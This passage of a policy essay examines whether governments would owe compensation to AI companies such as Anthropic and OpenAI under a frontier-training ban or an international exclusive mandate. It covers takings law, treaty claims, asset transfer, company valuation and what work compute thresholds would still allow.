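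OpenAI and Anthropic would have a stronger argument about their expectations than Allied-General, which knew from the beginning that it might never get an operating licence. They built their businesses when nobody needed federal permission to train a model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier development was an executive order requiring companies to share safety-test results, and the government revoked it in January 2025. The companies could say that they had invested in an industry the state had chosen not to regulate. The government would reply that the companies had always known of the danger. Anthropic warned of catastrophic risks in its share prospectus, so people who bought shares in November 2026 could hardly claim to be surprised by a safety law.

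Governments that expect to need a ban have a reason to start licensing early. Belfield suggests that a duty to notify the government of large training runs could grow into a duty to get a regulator's approval for each one. A company that bought its chips after such a law passed would be close to Allied-General's position, and a later ban would be much less likely to entitle it to compensation. The government would find it harder to avoid compensating companies for chips and contracts that predate the law.

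The owners' best argument is that governments would take over the business they had closed. Kansas closed Mugler's brewery but did not open one of its own. Under an exclusive mandate, governments would forbid the companies to train frontier models and then train such models themselves through a body they owned. In Forethought's version, the United States would also take a share of the profits. Anthropic's lawyers could argue that the government had not treated frontier training as harmful in itself and had instead moved a valuable business into public ownership. They could not argue this about a general halt, so an exclusive mandate is probably riskier for a government that doesn't want to pay.

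The government would answer that the danger depends on who does the work and under what controls. States keep weapons that they do not let private citizens own, and nobody thinks this takes the weapons business from those citizens. The body would train its own models on its own chips and acquire nothing from Anthropic. Closing Barnwell strengthened the government's position in talks with other countries, but the courts did not treat that benefit as acquiring the plant. A treaty could strengthen the government's case by giving companies some benefit in return, such as a licence to sell the body's models, rather like the transferable building rights in New York.

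The government would probably win under the existing cases, though I am no more confident than that about companies that invested before any licensing law. The Claims Court also asked whether the public should share a burden that would otherwise fall on one owner, and no American court has decided this for a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The companies might wait years to learn whether they would be compensated. The Claims Court held that Allied-General had sued too early, because the Commission had never formally refused its licence. If the treaty allowed applications for large training runs, as Forethought's draft does, a company would probably have to apply and be refused before it could claim compensation. A slow regulator could therefore delay the claim for a long time.

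### Would taking the weights?

A government that wanted the weights themselves would have much more trouble avoiding payment, because it would be acquiring something for the public's use, and a trained model is very likely to count as property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) established that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets. *United Nuclear Corporation v. The United States* quotes *Monsanto* to explain that constitutional law does not create property interests, which come from independent sources such as state law. State laws generally protect valuable information that its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret, and Claude's weights would fit that description. A company that has published a model's weights has no secret left for the government to take.

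Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the government safety data on its pesticides before it could sell them. Officials then used such data to judge competitors' applications. According to the Claims Court's account of the case, whether this was a taking depended largely on the law in force when the company submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for designated trade secrets, so using data submitted then could be a taking. After 1978, the statute explicitly allowed the government to use and disclose the data. A company that submitted data under the new rules did so voluntarily, in return for permission to sell its product, and could not claim a taking.

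A government might therefore require every frontier developer to deposit its weights in order to stay in business. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) suggests that the government would still have to pay for the weights of existing models. A federal scheme had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government. The Supreme Court treated this as a physical taking and held that the right to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for growers' property. Selling access to Claude looks more like selling raisins than like selling pesticide, which requires federal registration, at least until Congress creates a licence for dangerous models.

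The government's strongest argument is that copying differs from confiscation, because Anthropic would still have Claude and could still sell it. If the body kept its copy secure and used it only for safety research, the economic impact might be small. Anthropic would reply that a secret's value comes from keeping it from others. Its weights would give the body a starting point for better models that the law forbade Anthropic to build, and those models might replace Claude. I think Anthropic would have the stronger argument under most versions of the mandate, and the only real dispute would be over the amount of compensation.

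Ordering a company to delete its weights might cost the government less than ordering it to hand them over. The *Mugler* ruling allowed a state to destroy property that its owner was using to maintain a public nuisance, without treating this as a taking for public use. If a court accepted that a model was dangerous enough, the state might owe nothing for destroying it, but would owe a great deal for taking a copy. If the weights were deleted, though, the international body would have to train its own model.

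Congress dealt with a similar problem when it made atomic energy a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. Research facilities could stay private if they were too small to make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time, a threshold similar to a limit on training runs. The Act also revoked patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. It promised the patent owners just compensation and created a Patent Compensation Board to consider their claims.

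The 1946 promise of compensation was fairly cheap, because the government had paid for most of the wartime research and there was hardly any private nuclear industry to compensate. AI companies have developed their models largely with private money and keep many of their methods secret. Congress could cancel their patents without anyone's help, because patents are public documents. To get an unpatented training method, the international body would need the company's files and probably some of the people who wrote them. Congress could still follow the 1946 approach by promising owners compensation in the statute and letting a specialist board set the amount. It kept a similar rule for physical plants even after it let private firms back into the field in 1954. The Department of Justice points out that the 1954 Act requires the Commission to pay if it occupies or operates a private nuclear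 facility.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Other countries draw the line between taking and forbidding in different places. Germany closed a large private industry, nuclear power, in stages and paid for part of the loss. In 2002 it capped how much more electricity each nuclear power station could produce. Parliament raised the caps in late 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it reversed the increase and set closing dates for every reactor, the last in 2022.

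The energy companies complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 6 December 2016 that most of the law was valid. The closures were not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the power stations or the right to produce the electricity. But German law can also require compensation for some heavy restrictions on property, and the judges objected that RWE and Vattenfall could not use up all of their 2002 allowances before the closing dates, and that companies had spent money on their plants during the months when the law promised them longer lives. The same court rejected parliament's first remedy in 2020. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million. The companies dropped their lawsuits in return.

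The payment covered specific promises the state had broken, and was far less than the value of the whole business. A government that phased out frontier training gradually could face similar claims. If it allowed each company three more large runs before 2030 but then stopped all training in 2028 after a frightening accident, the companies might be entitled to compensation for the lost runs under the German approach. They might have received nothing if the government had closed the industry at once.

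Mistral and Google DeepMind's British operations could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property but gives states more freedom to control its use than to take it. China's constitution requires compensation for expropriation, but Chinese courts do not strike down laws that fail to provide it, so any compensation for DeepSeek's owners would be up to the government.

### Claims by foreign shareholders

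Foreign investors may have another route to compensation. Governments have signed well over two thousand investment treaties, in which each state promises to pay the other's investors if it expropriates them. Most let an investor bring a claim against the host state before an international tribunal. Vattenfall did this over the German closures, seeking several billion euros, and withdrew the claim as part of the 2021 settlement. The Swedish state owns Vattenfall, so government ownership would not necessarily prevent a fund such as Abu Dhabi's MGX from bringing a claim.

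These treaties matter most to minority shareholders. Under ordinary company law, usually only the company can sue for damage to its business. If Anthropic's founders agreed to hand its frontier work to the international body, Anthropic might have no claim, even if its other investors objected. But many investment tribunals let a foreign shareholder claim for the fall in the value of its own stake.

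Several of the biggest foreign investors in American AI, including MGX, Humain and SoftBank, would have no such treaty to use. The United States has no agreement with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Japan that would let their investors bring this kind of claim. It also has none with Britain that would help Alphabet if the British government closed DeepMind's London laboratory. It does have agreements with Singapore and South Korea. Investors sometimes get round the lack of a treaty by holding their shares through a company in a third country, but they have to do it before a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced its plans for plain cigarette packets, and a tribunal dismissed its claim in 2015 as an abuse.

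A state facing a claim would rely on the police-powers defence, the principle that a government owes no compensation for genuine, non-discriminatory regulation in the public interest. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company that made an ingredient of a petrol additive sought about $970 million after California banned the additive, which had polluted the state's groundwater. The tribunal rejected the claim, holding that such regulation is not an expropriation unless the government has given the investor a specific commitment not to introduce it. Newer American treaties include both this principle and a version of the three *Penn Central* factors, so an investor who would lose in an American court would probably lose before a tribunal too.

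The defence is weaker when the state acquires the property. Costa Rica took land for a nature reserve, and the tribunal in *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000) held that the environmental purpose did not reduce the state's duty to pay. The same rule would probably apply to a compulsory transfer of model weights. Under the contractor model, a state that hired one company and closed a foreign-owned competitor would also have to show that it was not discriminating.

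Some treaties have a separate exception for national security. The one between the United States and South Korea requires a tribunal to accept the exception whenever a state invokes it, while others give the tribunal more discretion to decide whether it applies. India cancelled a lease of satellite capacity partly to keep the radio spectrum for its armed forces, and in *CC/Devas v. India* (2016) the tribunal accepted the security defence for only 60% of the spectrum and treated the rest as an expropriation. If an international body sold AI services commercially, its members' security defence might also succeed only in part, because it is hard to describe selling office software as purely a security measure.

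The founding treaty could bar many of these claims, but only if it did so expressly. A later treaty normally prevails over an earlier one between the same states when the two conflict, but a ban on training does not conflict with a promise to compensate investors, because a state can enforce the ban and pay. The members would have to state that their investors could not use the older treaties to challenge the mandate. They would also have to cancel the clauses that often protect existing investments for 10 or 20 years after an investment treaty ends. Most European Union members agreed in 2020 to end their investment treaties with one another and cancel these clauses. Some tribunals kept hearing cases that investors had already started, so the members would do better to adopt the bar before anyone filed a claim.

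The member countries could not use a bar on investors' claims against investors from countries that stayed outside. If the United States joined and Singapore did not, a Singaporean shareholder in Anthropic would keep its rights under the US-Singapore trade agreement. The bar also could not remove anyone's rights under the Fifth Amendment. The members could, however, send all the claims to one new tribunal. The United States and Iran did something similar in 1981, when they ended lawsuits against Iran in American courts and moved the claims to a tribunal in The Hague. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), partly because the claimants could still take their claims to the tribunal. It left open whether the United States would owe them anything the tribunal failed to pay.

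## What would the international body take over, and what would it cost?

Member states might pay the companies because a court ordered them to, or because a negotiated sale would be quicker than a lawsuit. Either way, the price would depend on what the international body bought. The body would need the means to train a large model, but would have much less use for a sales department. Member governments could supply some things directly, such as electricity.

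### Weights, code and methods

The weights normally belong to the company that trained them, and they are the easiest asset to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. To run it, the body would also need the program that turns text into tokens and the code that spreads the model across many chips. To resume training where the company stopped, it would want the optimiser's records. Common training methods keep two running averages for every weight to help set the size of the next adjustment, and these averages can take up more space than the weights.

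A sale contract would have to list the versions it covered. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes them as variants of one underlying model. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos. A body that bought only Fable, the public version, might not get the abilities it most wanted to study.

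Existing weights would save the body time at the start, but newer models would soon surpass them. The training code and methods would remain useful for longer. The code prepares the data, runs the training, detects failing chips and tests the result. The methods include knowledge of which data mixtures work, which settings ruin a run and which promising ideas have already failed. The company owns its code and any methods its staff have written down, but the staff also know a great deal that they haven't written down.

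The international body might find Anthropic's code hard to use without Claude. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Few engineers can know code well when it grows that fast, so the body would probably want a working copy of Claude to maintain the code.

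### Data and its licences

Much of the text that AI companies train on comes from the public web, and they don't own it. Companies also buy books, license news archives, pay specialists to write examples and use some of their customers' conversations. The international body would need all these kinds of data, but companies could not simply sell them to it.

Under American law, a company that holds a non-exclusive copyright licence generally can't transfer it without the copyright owner's consent. If the body bought Anthropic's shares, Anthropic would still hold its licences, and most would continue unless they contained a clause about a change of owner. If the body instead bought only the files, it would have to negotiate with each publisher. It would probably get reasonable terms, because publishers could no longer make frontier developers bid against each other.

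The files might also lead to legal claims. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of books, and the settlement covered only past conduct. If the body made new copies and its immunity kept authors from suing it, they would presumably take their claims to the member governments.

### Chips, data centres and power

The body would need computers more than anything else, but the companies often have few to sell. Anthropic rents most of its capacity. Mint lists large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, AMD, Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom. In its amended share prospectus of 10 November, Anthropic slightly raised the total of its purchase commitments and leases, to $900.9 billion. About half is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic has also agreed to contracts without fixed dollar amounts, worth another $150 billion to $175 billion. Observer reports that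 some of the payments run until 2045.

The body could take over a company's computing contract only if the contract allowed it or the supplier agreed, and even then it might not keep the machines for long. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes a contract that SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus computing clusters. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. The two companies have since agreed to larger sums, but if the notice clause survives, SpaceX could use it to ask the body for a higher price.

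Sometimes the supplier doesn't own the chips either. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan for a separate company to borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect some of the lenders if the chips lost value. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed. If it did, the international body might need the agreement of the leasing company, its lenders and Broadcom before it could move the chips.

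The body could order new chips instead. Forethought suggests that governments commit early to buying a very large number, which would give Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC a reason to expand. Expansion would take years, so the existing data centres would be the only quick source of computing power. The body wouldn't need all of them, because much of their capacity serves customers. If it took them all, Claude and ChatGPT would go offline.

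Electricity contracts usually stay with the site, because the data centre's operator buys the power and the grid connection serves that location. Some AI companies also arrange their own supply. Observer cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, which Reuters could not verify. Governments could help supply power without buying anything from the companies. Forethought mentions commissioning power plants, waiving environmental restrictions and redirecting energy supplies.

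A company that feared seizure could make a transfer harder. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that an AI company place data centres and model weights in several countries so that no single government could take everything. A treaty covering all those countries would remove most of that protection. If one of them stayed outside the treaty, the international body might get only some of the computers, and a copy of the weights might remain beyond its control.

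### Customers

The body could train a model without any customers, but it might want the revenue from existing ones. In September 2026, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers were each spending at an annual rate of at least $100,000, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026). If the body took over these customers, it would also have to take on support staff, reliability commitments, and liability for failures.

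Some of the income would probably disappear anyway. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Those developers would have less reason to buy Claude's answers under an exclusive mandate. For most members, the simplest arrangement would be to leave the customers with the companies and charge for access to newer models.

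### Whose agreement a purchase would need

The body might have to negotiate with several parties to buy one model. For example, under the agreement OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI.

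OpenAI could therefore sell the body its weights only subject to Microsoft's rights, so Microsoft could continue to use a model that the body owned. That might be acceptable for an old model, but if the members thought a model too dangerous to leave in private hands, they would have to buy out Microsoft's licence separately. Microsoft would be in a strong bargaining position, since it also owns a large stake in OpenAI and would want a high price for both.

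The body would need other agreements too. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company, so its directors would have to approve a sale. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025 and would probably want to review the sale too. Amazon promised $50 billion in February 2026, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics. These investors may have contractual protections.

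On paper, Anthropic would be easier to buy. A merger of a Delaware company normally needs the approval of its board and a majority of shareholder votes. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' special share carries just over half of the votes, and four of the seven founders can decide how to cast it on ordinary matters. So four directors and four founders could, in principle, approve the sale. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so they could not block the sale as shareholders, but some own the computers that Claude runs on.

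Legislation could override many of these private rights, although each person or company that lost one might then claim compensation.

### Joining separate code and teams

If the body bought two companies, it could combine their data, methods and training software, and use their old models to write training examples for a new one. It could not make one better model by averaging the weights of Claude and GPT, because the models have different internal structures and vocabularies. A number at one position in Claude's file has no counterpart in GPT's.

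The software would take the longest to transfer. InterCapital notes that Anthropic's computing capacity is spread over three families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors. Each needs its own low-level code. To move a method from one company's system to another's, engineers would rewrite its code, train a small model on both systems and check that the errors fell at the same rate. Then they would repeat the test with larger models, because some faults appear only when thousands of chips have run together for weeks.

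The body's safest course would be to do its first large training run on one company's system and add the other companies' methods gradually. That company would have a big advantage, since its engineers would already know the system and their former rivals would have to learn it. If the body wrote a new system to be fair to everyone, it would lose time and introduce new faults. It could also run two systems and compare them, but that would use more staff and chips.

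Google combined its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released the first Gemini models that December. Merging OpenAI and Anthropic would probably take longer. Google's groups already had the same owner and used the same company's chips, and nobody had to negotiate a price. OpenAI and Anthropic have been rivals for years, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction.

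Competition law would also slow the planning, because rivals generally can't share their secrets before a merger is complete. In one version of Bostrom's model, a favoured company buys its competitors, and he suggests that the American government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. An international merger would need similar exemptions in other countries.

### The Manhattan Project's contractors

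The United States has used private companies for secret work without buying them. During the Second World War, the Army's Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hired industrial firms to design and operate its plants. The government owned the land, buildings, equipment and product, while the companies employed most of the staff and recovered their costs.

The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and it accepted a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. The government got the patents and agreed to cover DuPont's losses, because nobody knew how dangerous the work would be. DuPont left in 1946, and General Electric took over the site. Other firms wanted more than a token fee. Tennessee Eastman, part of the photography company Kodak, ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge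 for $22,500 a month, plus fees that depended on how much of the separation equipment it operated.

The laboratories that followed the project worked in much the same way. The University of California had operated Los Alamos since 1943, and the scientists were its employees. AT&T ran the Sandia laboratory through its manufacturing arm from 1949 to 1993 without a fee. The Department of Energy still uses contractors at 16 of its 17 national laboratories. It reimburses their costs and usually pays a fee that depends partly on performance. It can replace a contractor without moving the laboratory. In 2006, a company formed by the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and two partners took over Los Alamos, and most of the staff changed employers.

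An international body could copy this arrangement by owning the weights and computers while Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff ran the training for a fee. But the wartime government had paid for its plants from the beginning, so it had no existing nuclear business to buy. DuPont's shareholders also kept a profitable chemical company.

Anthropic's only business is AI, and a fee would replace little of the company's value. If the body spent $100 billion a year through Anthropic and paid a 5% fee, Anthropic would earn $5 billion a year. If investors valued the company at 20 times that income, the contract would be worth $100 billion, or about one-fifteenth of Anthropic's value at its offer price. A fee large enough to leave shareholders as well off as before would amount to buying the company in instalments.

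Modern defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin own much of what they use and trade on the stock market, but Bostrom points out that the American government still controls them closely. It is their main customer, decides who gets security clearance and places its own staff in their factories. An international body that controlled AI companies this way would avoid a purchase, but it would own less of the knowledge and equipment.

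### What the companies are worth

Belfield argued in 2024 that buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars. At the time, the total was that high only if it included very large companies such as Google and Microsoft. Buying just Anthropic and OpenAI would now cost that much.

OpenAI's value rose from $852 billion in March 2026 to $1.25 trillion in November. It had sought about $1.4 trillion, but investors had become worried about data-centre spending and possible obstacles to construction after the American midterm elections, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Anthropic's value rose even faster. Investors were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion in early November. The offer price of $83 a share, set on 18 November, valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares.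 The first trade the next morning, at $111.50, implied about $2 trillion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports.

The choice of date could therefore change the bill by hundreds of billions of dollars. Treaty negotiations would probably last for years, and investors would start selling as soon as a ban looked likely. A rule that uses the price just before the final announcement might therefore leave out most of the loss.

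When Britain nationalised its railways in 1948, the law valued each share at the higher of two average prices. One was from early November 1946, shortly before the government published its bill, and the other was from February to July 1945, before the Labour government took office. This protected owners whose shares had fallen because Labour won the election. A treaty could use a similar rule, but AI companies change so quickly that the early date would be less fair if it came several years before the purchase.

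The AI divisions of larger firms have no such market price. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price in June 2026, but that included its rocket and satellite businesses as well as xAI. Someone would have to estimate how much of Alphabet's value came from Google DeepMind. The owners' experts would presumably credit DeepMind with much more of the future profit from Google's search engine than the body's experts would.

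### One company under three pricing rules

Anthropic has published enough about its finances for a rough calculation. Suppose governments announce the mandate just after the offer price is set, so they value the company at $83 a share. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It received about $79.4 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from selling shares to business partners. Ignoring anything it has spent since September and any fees on the private sale, it has about $237 billion, which a buyer of the whole company would also get.

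**Full market value.** The body buys every share, including those employees have yet to receive, at the offer price and without the premium bidders normally pay for control. The total is $1.5 trillion, or about $1.26 trillion after subtracting the cash. This estimate ignores what employees would pay to exercise their options. A wholly owned subsidiary holds about 847 million of the shares, so some $70 billion of the payment might return to the body, unless the subsidiary had to spend it on its public purpose.

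The body would take copies of the weights, code, written methods and data, and pay what it cost to develop them. Anthropic would keep everything else. CIOL gives Anthropic's revenue and operating losses for the first nine months of 2025 and 2026, which together imply about $42 billion of operating costs. Adding $10 billion for the periods these figures leave out, and assuming that half of the total went into developing models, gives a price of $26 billion. The price is this low partly because Anthropic has needed little of its investors' money. Thezvi notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

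**Market value without future frontier models.** The body buys all of Anthropic but pays only for its cash and existing business. Revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year for five years, then stops because customers move to the body's newer models. Without frontier training to pay for, Anthropic keeps 25% of its revenue as after-tax profit, or about $17 billion a year. Discounting those profits by 10% a year, because money due later is worth less today, gives $64 billion. Adding the cash brings the total to about $300 billion.

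| Pricing rule | What the body gets | What the body pays, less any cash it acquires | What the owners have afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full market value | The whole company | About $1.26 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Cost of the assets taken | Copies of weights, code, methods and data | $26 billion | About $326 billion, including the company they keep |
| Market value without future frontier models | The whole company | $64 billion | About $300 billion |

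On these assumptions, about $1.2 trillion of the offer price, or 80%, depends on models that Anthropic has not yet built. Even if revenue doubled at once, lasted ten years and produced a profit of 40%, the existing business and the cash would be worth about $570 billion, well under half the offer price.

Paying the owners $300 billion for the company would not really compensate them for the ban, because their shares would be worth roughly that much if governments banned frontier training and paid nothing. They would do slightly better if the body paid for copies at cost, because they would keep the remaining business and receive another $26 billion, assuming the body did not use the copies to take Anthropic's customers.

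All of this also depends on the computing contracts. The two lower figures for the company's remaining value assume that suppliers release Anthropic from paying for computing power it no longer needs, or that the body takes over the payments. Otherwise the payments due in the first year would exceed Anthropic's revenue, and its existing business might be worth nothing. The $1.5 trillion price already reflects these obligations, but the body would still have to meet them after the purchase. It could use much of the computing power itself, but members would need to budget for the payments.

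### Ways to pay, and who would pay

Paying cash would give the owners certainty and end the companies' influence over the project, but governments would have to raise the whole price at once. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or over $30 billion in today's money. Buying Anthropic alone at full market value would cost tens of times as much, not including the cost of training models.

Governments could give the owners bonds instead. The British railway shareholders received government-guaranteed stock that paid 3% a year. Interest on $1.5 trillion of bonds at 4% would be $60 billion a year. Owners who wanted cash could sell their bonds, though prices might fall if many sold at once.

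Belfield suggests that lenders might charge less if several countries each borrowed part of the money, because no single government would carry all the risk. He notes that governments borrowed heavily for the world wars, the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, but refused to borrow trillions for clean energy. Governments would probably find the money more easily after a frightening AI accident. Such an accident would also reduce the companies' market value, so a government that waited might pay less but would have taken a much greater risk.

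Paying the companies' shareholders with shares in the body would avoid the borrowing. But even at Anthropic's offer price, the equity that Forethought sets aside for outside buyers would cover Anthropic and OpenAI only if the whole body were worth about $12 trillion. The shares would also be hard to sell unless the members created a market for them. Pension funds that now own Anthropic shares might not accept non-voting shares in an organisation that governments could redesign a few years later.

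Royalties could help settle the argument over future models. The owners would receive an agreed percentage of the body's sales, so they would earn more if frontier AI proved as profitable as they had claimed. At a 10% royalty over 20 years, with the same discount rate as before, the body would need sales of about $75 billion a year to pay Anthropic's owners the $64 billion that its existing business is worth. Anthropic already sells nearly that much, so royalties could cover this part fairly easily. To pay the owners the other $1.2 trillion, the body would need sales of about $1.4 trillion a year, which would make it one of the largest businesses in history.

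Guaranteed contracts would mainly help suppliers. If the body took over Anthropic's leases, Amazon, Google and SpaceX would keep their income, and Anthropic would be freed from a debt it could no longer afford. Some suppliers also own shares in the AI companies. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC joined Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale, according to The Tech Portal. These suppliers might accept a lower price for their shares in return for large chip orders. Other shareholders would get no chip orders, so they would have good reason to object if the suppliers had influenced the price.

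The host state is the most obvious payer, since its laws would close the companies and its courts would hear the claims. It would also recover some of the money by taxing the owners' gains. But American taxpayers might ask why they should buy an asset to benefit other countries, and Dutch or Australian taxpayers might ask why they should pay American shareholders.

Forethought's draft lets members contribute goods and services as well as money, which suggests one way round this. The United States could buy Anthropic and hand it over as part of its contribution. If the nine founding members instead split the $1.5 trillion in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay about $1.16 trillion and the other eight about $340 billion between them. The international body could reward larger contributors using the F-35 programme as a model. Belfield describes three tiers of partner in that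 programme, which differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft.

Members could also make the body pay later from its own income. Governments would find that easier to approve, because the cost would not appear in their budgets straight away unless they guaranteed the debt. But the body would need a commercial product soon after it opened. If it owed $60 billion a year in interest, its managers would be under pressure to release models quickly and sell them widely, even when its researchers wanted more time to test them.

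## What could the companies still do below the threshold?

A company that the international body neither bought nor hired would have to earn its income from work the treaty still allowed. The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, so the outcome could range from companies selling slowly ageing products to an industry much like today's.

### Which models each limit would have allowed

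Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, and the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses the same limit. Forethought would start at 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft agreement calls for a halt without appointing a sole developer, but it lists permitted work in much more detail than the proposals for an exclusive mandate do.

The lower limit would have excluded most well-known models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. They put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit.

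Some useful models would have fallen below the threshold. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, that took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The version with 70 billion weights took about 6 × 10²⁴ and would have been illegal. Companies could train larger models within the limit by building ones that use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but applies only 37 billion of them to each token, so training it took much less compute than if it used all of them.

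Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every model with a published estimate of training compute up to the summer of 2025, including xAI's Grok 4, estimated at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The companies don't publish figures for their newest models. Frontier training runs were growing four- or fivefold a year up to 2024, and if that continued, the largest runs of late 2026 used between 3 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The limit may already be below the frontier, although growth could have slowed as companies spent more of their computing on running models.

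Companies could still face oversight below the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a second, lower threshold above which national regulators would audit each training run. Scher and colleagues' draft sets its lower threshold at 10²² FLOP. Above that, a company would have to submit its training code and data and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began. The draft has safeguards against copying, but the company would still have to show its methods to both governments.

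### Selling and running existing models

Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running the models they already have. This is partly because developers have published the weights of many models above the limit, and no government could stop people from using their copies. Owners would also keep their chips, but any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

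Neither Hausenloy and colleagues nor Forethought settles whether companies could keep selling existing models above the limit. A ban on selling them would cut Anthropic's revenue from about $68 billion a year to almost nothing. It would also affect companies unevenly, because governments could make Anthropic switch off Claude but couldn't switch off downloaded copies of DeepSeek-R1. Some of Anthropic's customers would presumably move to those copies.

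Even the permission in Scher and colleagues' draft looks less secure than it did. It rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If a system could, they argue, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so negotiators who followed the same reasoning in 2027 might let Claude serve ordinary customers but forbid its use in AI research. Anthropic would then have to monitor what customers asked Claude to do.

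A company can also get better results from an old model by using more computation on each answer. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce several answers and pick the best. None of this changes the weights, so it isn't training under Scher and colleagues' definition, and they explicitly exclude prompting from the methods they would control. But they would restrict research into better algorithms for running models, so a company might not be allowed to look for better ways to use the extra computation.

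Inspectors could make this more expensive. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so the draft lets inspectors require slower connections. That would probably raise the cost of serving the largest models, which companies spread over many chips. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn the chips off.

Some proposals would also cap the speed at which an AI system runs, for example at 10²⁰ FLOP a second, which is roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed. The biggest services might exceed that cap if every copy of a model counted towards one total, but hardly any customer would notice it if each conversation counted separately.

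### Updating old models and copying them into new ones

Scher and colleagues' draft would set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of any model that existed before the agreement, a tenth of what a new model could use. That is generous for fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model a little more for a particular purpose. If a model applies 100 billion weights to each token, a law firm that adapted it with 10 million tokens of its own documents would use 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model's developer could add about 170 billion tokens of recent text before reaching the limit. The draft leaves open whether the count would restart at zero for a second update.

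Reinforcement learning would be much more restricted. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. DeepSeek used this method to turn the base version of V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Scher and colleagues' estimates of training compute for the two models differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are rounded, but even half that difference would be five times the limit on further training.

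If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the example model needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to write it and another 6 × 10¹⁵ to learn from it, so the limit would still allow about 12 million attempts. A company might use them to make its model better at accounting or at working with a customer's software, but they probably wouldn't be enough to produce a new generation of models.

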